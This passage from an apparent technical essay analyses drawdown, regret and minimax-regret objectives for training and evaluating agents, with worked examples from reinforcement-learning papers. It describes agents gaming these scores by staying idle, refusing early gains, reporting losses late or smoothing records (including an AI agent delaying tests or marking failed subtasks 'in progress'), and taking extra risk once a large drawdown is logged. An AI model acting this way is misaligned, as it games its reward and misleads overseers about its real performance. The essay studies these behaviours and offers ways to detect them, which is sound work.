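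An agent that works for months on incoming requests is a better candidate for drawdown, even if the requests are unrelated. Their order is informative because a software update or a new kind of request may make the agent worse from a particular date. An evaluator can subtract the expected score on each request from the agent's actual score, then track the drawdown of the running total. Factories have used almost the same calculation, called CUSUM, since the 1950s to detect when a production process goes wrong. Van Hemert and colleagues found that drawdown rules can similarly help detect fund managers who have lost their ability to outperform, for example because of staff turnover or new competition.

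The evaluator still needs to know how much drawdown to expect from luck. A limit scaled up from the noise in single steps can be too low. Landolfi simulated returns with long memory, in which past gains and losses continue to influence later ones. Maximum drawdowns were deeper, almost entirely because the spread of cumulative returns grew faster than the square root of time.

If the evaluator can run the baseline, they don't need to choose a formula. They can run it many times at full length, pair up the runs, and calculate the maximum drawdown of one run's lead over the other in each pair. These drawdowns show how large a shortfall arises between two equally good agents on this task, including any effect of errors that cluster together. The agent's shortfall against the baseline is unremarkable if 30% of the pairs have a larger one, but bad luck is a poor explanation if only 1% do.

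## Training an agent on the score, and how it can lower the score without doing better

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of per-step rewards, but maximum drawdown is not such a sum. A developer can fix this by giving the agent more information about its own past. It is harder to stop the agent from lowering its drawdown in ways that nobody wants.

### What the agent has to remember

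Suppose an agent is 5 points below its peak with one step left, and its score is its final total minus its maximum drawdown. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain 12 points or lose 10. If its worst drawdown so far is 5, losing would lower its total by 10 and raise its maximum drawdown by 10, so the gamble changes its expected score by $(12 - 20)/2 = -4$. If its worst drawdown so far is 30, losing would leave the maximum at 30, so the gamble changes its expected score by $(12 - 10)/2 = 1$. The agent should refuse the gamble in the first case and accept it in the second, although the task and the current drawdown are the same. A reward that depends only on the present situation and the chosen action can't lead the agent to both choices.

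The solution is to make the past part of the situation. The agent needs to observe its current total and the running maximum, or just the gap between them, $D_t$, together with the worst drawdown so far, which we can call $X_t$. When the agent earns $r_{t+1}$ points, these change to

$$D_{t+1} = \max(D_t - r_{t+1},\, 0), \qquad X_{t+1} = \max(X_t,\, D_{t+1}).$$

The developer can then use standard training methods, with a reward of $r_{t+1} - \lambda\,(X_{t+1} - X_t)$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The increases in $X$ add up to the maximum drawdown, so the rewards for the whole run add up to the points earned minus $\lambda$ times the maximum drawdown.

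This only works exactly without discounting. Many methods multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that passes, so a late fall is penalized less than an early one. With a factor of 0.99, delaying a fall by 100 steps reduces its penalty to about 37% of the original.

A developer who cares most about the worst rollouts, which CED measures, can apply the penalty at the end of each run. For a threshold $\zeta$, the agent loses $\max(X_T - \zeta,\, 0)/(1-\alpha)$ points. The developer trains with several thresholds and keeps the policy for which $\zeta$ plus the average penalty is smallest.

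### Combining rewards in other ways

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the agent combines rewards, without changing the rewards or the state. An ordinary agent values a situation with the Bellman equation, which adds the next reward to the discounted value of the situation that follows. Tang and colleagues replace the addition with other operations. A designer chooses some statistics, their starting values, a rule for updating them with one more reward, and a final calculation that turns them into a score. The updates start with the last reward and work backwards. To compute the mean, for example, the agent keeps a count and a sum, updates both with each reward, and divides the sum by the count at the end.

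Tang and colleagues' list of objectives includes the discounted sum, minimum, maximum, mean, range, variance and $k$-th largest reward. The mean and variance together give the Sharpe ratio. The method doesn't directly support the median, which needs more and more memory as the record grows, and they leave CVaR for future work.

Drawdown isn't on the list, but maximum drawdown meets their definition. Let $L$ be the deepest fall below the starting point of the remaining record and $X$ the maximum drawdown of that record, with both at zero when nothing remains. Adding an earlier reward $r$ changes them to

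$$L' = \max(L - r,\, 0), \qquad X' = \max(X,\, L').$$

For the path 100, 120, 90, 110, the rewards are 20, −30 and 20. Working backwards, the pair $(L, X)$ starts at $(0, 0)$, stays at $(0, 0)$, then becomes $(30, 30)$ and finally $(10, 30)$. The final $X$ is 30, which is the correct maximum drawdown.

These two numbers are enough to evaluate a fixed policy when nothing is random, but they don't identify the best policy. Suppose an agent can finish a run either by losing 10 points or by gaining 20 and then losing 12. If it is 5 points below its peak, the first ending gives a maximum drawdown of 15 and the second gives 12. If it is at its peak, the first gives 10 and the second still gives 12. The agent therefore needs to know its current drawdown to choose the better ending.

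Average drawdown is even harder to calculate backwards. An earlier peak raises the drawdown at every later time until the record passes that peak, so you would have to store every level the running maximum reaches. Calculating forwards requires only the current drawdown, a total and a count.

Randomness can also make an algorithm understate the expected maximum drawdown if it takes averages before maxima. If a coin toss decides whether an agent's drawdown is 10 at the first step and 0 at the second, or the reverse, the maximum is always 10, so the expected maximum is 10. But the average drawdown at each step is 5, so the algorithm would return 5, half the true figure. Tang and colleagues discuss this kind of mismatch and leave a full study of it for later.

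Their approach is more clearly useful for the Sharpe ratio. They trained agents to divide money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500 using data from 2006 to 2021. Agents trained on the exact ratio averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. Each method had five runs, with standard deviations of around 1, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

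### Penalising the level, the increases or the maximum

A developer can penalise drawdown in at least three ways. The agent can pay at every step for its current drawdown, pay only when its drawdown increases, or pay only when it sets a new record:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value path | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 100 | |
| Current drawdown | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
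| Increase in drawdown | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Increase in worst drawdown so far | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If the penalty is on the level of drawdown, the agent is penalized at every step it spends below its peak. This encourages recovery, but it also encourages an agent that can end its own run to stop early. An agent that is 20 points below its peak with 50 steps left could avoid up to 1,000 points of penalty by stopping. The developer can prevent this by adding the final drawdown to the penalty once for every step that remains.

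When drawdown is measured in units, it rises by exactly the amount of each loss, wherever the peak is, so a penalty on increases in drawdown is a penalty on losses. The total of 30 in the table is the loss of 20 plus the loss of 10. The penalty makes losses count for more than gains but ignores the order in which they happen, and that order was the main reason for using drawdown. When drawdown is measured in percentages, the peak matters only because each loss is divided by it.

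Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, used this kind of penalty to train an agent that moves money between cash and a fund tracking the S&P 500. From 2020 to 2022, the agent gained 27.6% with a maximum drawdown of 18.5%, while holding the fund gained 17.6% with a drawdown of 34.1%. But the penalty's weight was small, starting at 0.05 and rising to at most 0.125 when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, was far above its recent average. A loss from the peak counted for at most about 12.5% more than a gain of the same size. The agent also controlled only 40% of each position, and a fixed rule based on recent price trends and the VIX set the other 60%. Duong and Huynh attribute the results to the rule and the learned policy together, and the rule probably did more than the penalty to reduce drawdown.

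For comparison, they trained an agent with a penalty on the level. In the main test, it had a maximum drawdown of 9.5% and gained only 5.9%. Over five runs, however, they report an average drawdown of 35.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The main run should be one of the five, but five numbers with that average and spread can't include 9.5%, so the effect of the level penalty is unclear. On two other funds, the agent's results were identical to buying and holding.

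Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, penalised the level of drawdown more heavily, with a daily penalty based on the square of the agent's percentage drawdown. The agent trained on data from 2013 to 2018, then traded 30 large technology and other Nasdaq stocks. From 2019 to 2023 it gained 190% with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%, while holding equal amounts of the same stocks gained 244% with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. In 2022 the agent lost 39%, while the equal holdings lost 29%.

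The agent did badly even by its own score. With the published coefficients, the penalty for a single day at a 10% drawdown was about five times the reward for the whole 190% gain. Holding cash would have scored far better. The agent may have done badly because its listed inputs include its cash, its holdings, prices, technical indicators and news scores, but not its running maximum. It can therefore receive the same inputs on a day at a new high and a day 30% below it, although the penalties are very different. Duong and Huynh did include the current drawdown among their agent's inputs.

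### What lower drawdown costs

In *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of a drawdown penalty in a simulated market where they know the best policy without the penalty. Their investor divides money among 100 stocks and cash for a month, starting with an average wealth of 1. They estimated the stocks' average returns and correlations from five years of data on S&P 100 companies.

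The state also included a slow-moving version of the running maximum. On each trading day when wealth was above this mark, the mark rose by about 4% of the gap. Otherwise it stayed where it was. A neural network learned how much of each stock to hold, with a penalty for how long and how far wealth was below the mark.

The results use the certainty equivalent, the fixed sum that a cautious investor would accept in place of an uncertain final wealth:

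| Policy | Mean drawdown over time | Certainty equivalent of final wealth | Certainty equivalent after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without a penalty | 0.00785 | 1.613 | 1.310 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.00382 | 1.448 | 1.338 |
| Best policy, scaled back in drawdowns | 0.00804 | 1.418 | 1.273 |
| Equal amounts in all stocks | 0.00080 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| Cash only | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

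The penalty cut mean drawdown by about 51% but lowered the certainty equivalent of final wealth from 1.61 to 1.45, a loss of about a quarter of the investor's gain over cash. Whether the reduction is worth that loss depends on why the investor cares about drawdown. A simple rule that reduces all holdings during a drawdown lowered the certainty equivalent by even more and slightly raised mean drawdown, probably because smaller holdings also recover more slowly.

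The investor in this model can borrow and sell short without limit, so nobody should expect gains of 60% in a month from a real portfolio. The slow-moving mark barely rises during a one-day peak, so drawdowns measured from the actual running maximum were larger than those in the table.

### Training on regret

In a market, a developer can calculate what any other allocation would have earned, so regret is available as a training reward. Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, trained agents to divide money among shares, government bonds and a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The reward was the average return of the agent's allocation over the next 14 business days minus that of an "oracle" allocation, which the researchers calculated from future prices. They also trained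 agents on a reward from earlier work that includes maximum drawdown. The table gives yearly returns followed by maximum drawdowns in three test periods, averaged over 20 agents of each kind:

| | Before the pandemic | Pandemic | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60/40 mix | 5.6%, 12.2% | 10.5%, 21.6% | −2.6%, 22.5% |
| Trained with drawdown | 4.1%, 7.3% | 7.2%, 13.4% | −3.8%, 22.4% |
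| Trained on regret | 6.4%, 10.8% | 12.8%, 26.6% | −0.7%, 20.5% |

The agents trained on regret earned the most in every period. Those trained with drawdown had much smaller falls in the first two periods but lost this advantage in the third, when share and bond prices both fell and bonds no longer protected against losses.

Subtracting the oracle's return barely changes the goal of training. The agent can affect that return only slightly, through trading costs, so the policy with the lowest total regret is the one with the highest total return. The subtraction may still help an agent learn, because it removes market movements that affect every allocation alike.

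Training against the worst missed opportunity changes which policy is best. If the baseline's reward is observable at every step, a developer can apply the state method from the start of this section to the agent's lead over the baseline. $D_t$ is then the drawdown of the lead, and $X_t$ is the largest interval regret so far. This training method seems untested. Researchers have done much more work on the worst case across different tasks.

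### Searching for the tasks with the most regret

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, an algorithm in which one program designs training environments, such as mazes, to maximise an agent's regret while the agent learns to reduce it. PAIRED estimates regret by training a second agent in the same environments and subtracting the first agent's score from the second's. The designer program earns no reward for a maze with no way out, because regret there is zero. A designer trained to minimise the agent's score could simply build such mazes.

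*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

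Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds in the other 99%, so its average is only one percentage point below the best possible. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes after training, the mouse fails in 90% of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes where the two goals conflict, $\beta$ the share after training, and $C$ an amount by which a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can fall short of the best possible return in such a maze. Returns lie between 0 and 1. If the developer accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short after training.

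Minimax regret rules this out. Any policy whose largest expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum falls at most $\varepsilon$ short after training, whatever the mixture of mazes. The agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in all of them, and the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and so in any mixture. If the agent can't see everything relevant, the guarantee is weaker, because even the best policy may have some regret.

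The guarantee assumes that training can reach the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct there. If a developer doesn't know how the agent should behave in a rare situation, choosing that situation more often for training won't solve the problem.

#### Three maze tasks

Besides the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one in which the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for dishes. In a third task, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is valuable. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that collects every key wastes time. The researchers varied the share of unusual mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

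With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the agents needed about 10% unusual mazes to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods store mazes with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner task, they all worked with 1% unusual mazes, and some worked with fewer. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the stored mazes. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible return, it was highly robust in all three tasks at every share of unusual mazes above zero. With no unusual mazes, it could succeed only if its random changes could create some.

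#### When the estimate of regret is wrong

The researchers got those exact figures by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is impossible for most tasks. They therefore also tested an estimate, the agent's highest return so far in a maze minus its current average return there. This estimate is essentially the agent's drawdown in that maze.

Estimating regret from the best recorded return has the same weakness as drawdown in the idle account, because an agent that has never done well in a maze appears to have missed little. In the key task, agents rarely earn a high return by chance in the unusual mazes, so the recorded best stays too low and the method fails to select the mazes with the most real regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. PAIRED's second agent can help only if it does better than the first. If neither has learned to open the chests efficiently,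 their scores are similar and the estimated regret is close to zero.

### Doing nothing

An agent can also lower a score in ways the developer did not intend. In a simulated moon landing, Tang and colleagues trained an agent on its total reward minus the variance of its rewards. Landing brings one very large reward and crashing brings one very large penalty. Either would raise the variance, so the agent avoided both and stayed in the air until the mission ended.

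A drawdown penalty can make trying to land a bad choice, even though it doesn't reduce the reward for landing. Suppose a landing scores 100 points, a crash scores −100, and staying in the air scores 0. If the agent lands safely 70% of the time, trying to land scores 40 on average. If the developer also subtracts twice the maximum drawdown, a crash scores −300 and trying averages −20, so staying in the air is better. The agent then stops practicing, and its landings never become safe enough to be worth attempting.

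To detect this, a developer can score a do-nothing policy on the same tasks. If the trained agent rarely acts and scores hardly any better, the penalty is probably too strong. Raising the penalty gradually during training gives the agent time to practise before it faces the full penalty. Karzanov and colleagues did this with trading costs, because agents that faced the full cost from the start often settled on a constant allocation or did badly on new data.

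Introducing the score gradually doesn't help if doing nothing is still the best policy under the final score. In that case, the developer should calculate drawdown from the agent's lead over a baseline that does the task, instead of from the agent's total, so that an idle agent falls behind. An agent could then get a perfect drawdown score by copying the baseline, so the developer must also reward the lead.

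### Refusing early gains

Suppose an agent can sign a contract that gives it 20 points now and takes away 5 in each of the next three steps. If it signs, its total goes 0, 20, 15, 10, 5, which is never lower than if it had refused. But the maximum drawdown is 15, and subtracting even half of that from the final total leaves a score of −2.5, so the agent scores higher by refusing and staying at 0.

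An agent trained with a drawdown penalty can learn to exploit the score's failure of dominance by refusing gains, which is hard to notice because the record doesn't show the gains it refused. A developer can check for this by training a second agent without the penalty and running both on the same tasks. On some tasks, the second agent's total may match or exceed the first's at every step, yet its drawdown score is worse. If this happens often, the first agent is probably avoiding peaks.

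Recording only value that the agent could keep fixes this problem. The contract in the example commits the agent to 15 points of costs, so the contract is worth 5 points on signing, not 20. The value path is then 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, which has no drawdown, and the agent has no reason to refuse the contract. For a coding agent, the running maximum should include only versions of the program that the agent could have saved and delivered.

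A slow-moving maximum like the one in Cohen and colleagues' experiment also reduces the penalty for brief peaks. But it is a cruder solution, because it doesn't distinguish a profit the agent could have kept but lost from one it could never have kept.

### Reporting losses late or gradually

An agent or manager who controls the record can lower drawdown without changing what happens. Suppose an account really goes 100, 120, 90, 110, but its owner reports half of each change at once and half one period later:

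| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 30 |
| Reported value | 100 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 110 | 10 |

Both records end at 110, but the reported drawdown is a third of the true one. Each reported value is an average of the current and previous true values, and drawdown is convex, so this kind of smoothing cannot increase maximum drawdown.

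In 2004, Getmansky, Lo and Makarov modelled each return a hedge fund reports as a weighted average of its recent true returns. This smoothing may be deliberate, but it can also happen unintentionally when assets trade so rarely that their latest prices are out of date. In the model, smoothing leaves the average return unchanged, but it makes the fund look less volatile and makes successive reported returns correlated.

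That correlation is a warning sign but not proof, since real losses also come in runs. The evidence is stronger if the reported value jumps whenever an outsider checks it. An AI agent could produce the same effect by delaying its tests until it has repaired whatever it broke, or by marking a failed subtask as "in progress". Discounted rewards increase the incentive to delay.

The evaluator should therefore take the measurements and decide when to take them. For a coding agent, this could mean running a fixed set of tests after every step, on a copy of the code that the agent can't change. If some values only become available later, the evaluator can use them to correct the earlier record before calculating the drawdown.

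### Taking risks once a large drawdown is on record

An agent with a worst drawdown of 30 and a current drawdown of 5 can lose another 25 points before its maximum drawdown increases. If maximum drawdown is its whole score, avoiding those losses doesn't improve the score. If the score also includes the final total, losing 25 points lowers it by 25. With a penalty weight of 1, the same loss could have lowered the score by up to 50 before the earlier fall, so the agent will now take some gambles it would have refused then. Adding the worst drawdown to the agent's state makes training accurate, but it also lets the agent detect exactly when the penalty no longer applies.

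The drawdown reward that Karzanov and colleagues took from earlier work can even favour losses. For a return $r$, a maximum drawdown $\mathrm{MDD}$ and a desired limit $a$, it is

$$\frac{k}{1+e^{-r}}\left(e^{a} - e^{\mathrm{MDD}}\right),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. Once the maximum drawdown exceeds the limit, the bracket is negative. The fraction in front grows with the return, so a gain makes the reward worse, and a loss that doesn't deepen the maximum makes it better. The effect is small for daily returns, because the penalty for a 1% gain is only about 1% larger than for a 1% loss. But it points in the wrong direction at exactly the time when the developer wants the agent to be careful.

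An agent that behaves this way changes how much risk it takes after a large fall. A developer can test for this by comparing the agent's choices when the worst drawdown on record is small and when it is large, keeping the current drawdown and the options the same. In a simulator, the developer need only edit the recorded worst drawdown and see whether the agent takes bigger risks.

Penalising average drawdown removes the incentive, because at a drawdown of 30 the agent is penalised for 30 points at every step, even if an earlier drawdown was larger. Penalising the worst individual steps would also continue to penalise later losses. But Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* that their own measure of this kind can't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. Average drawdown can make that distinction. The developer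 can still calculate the maximum drawdown after training if clients or regulators want to know it.
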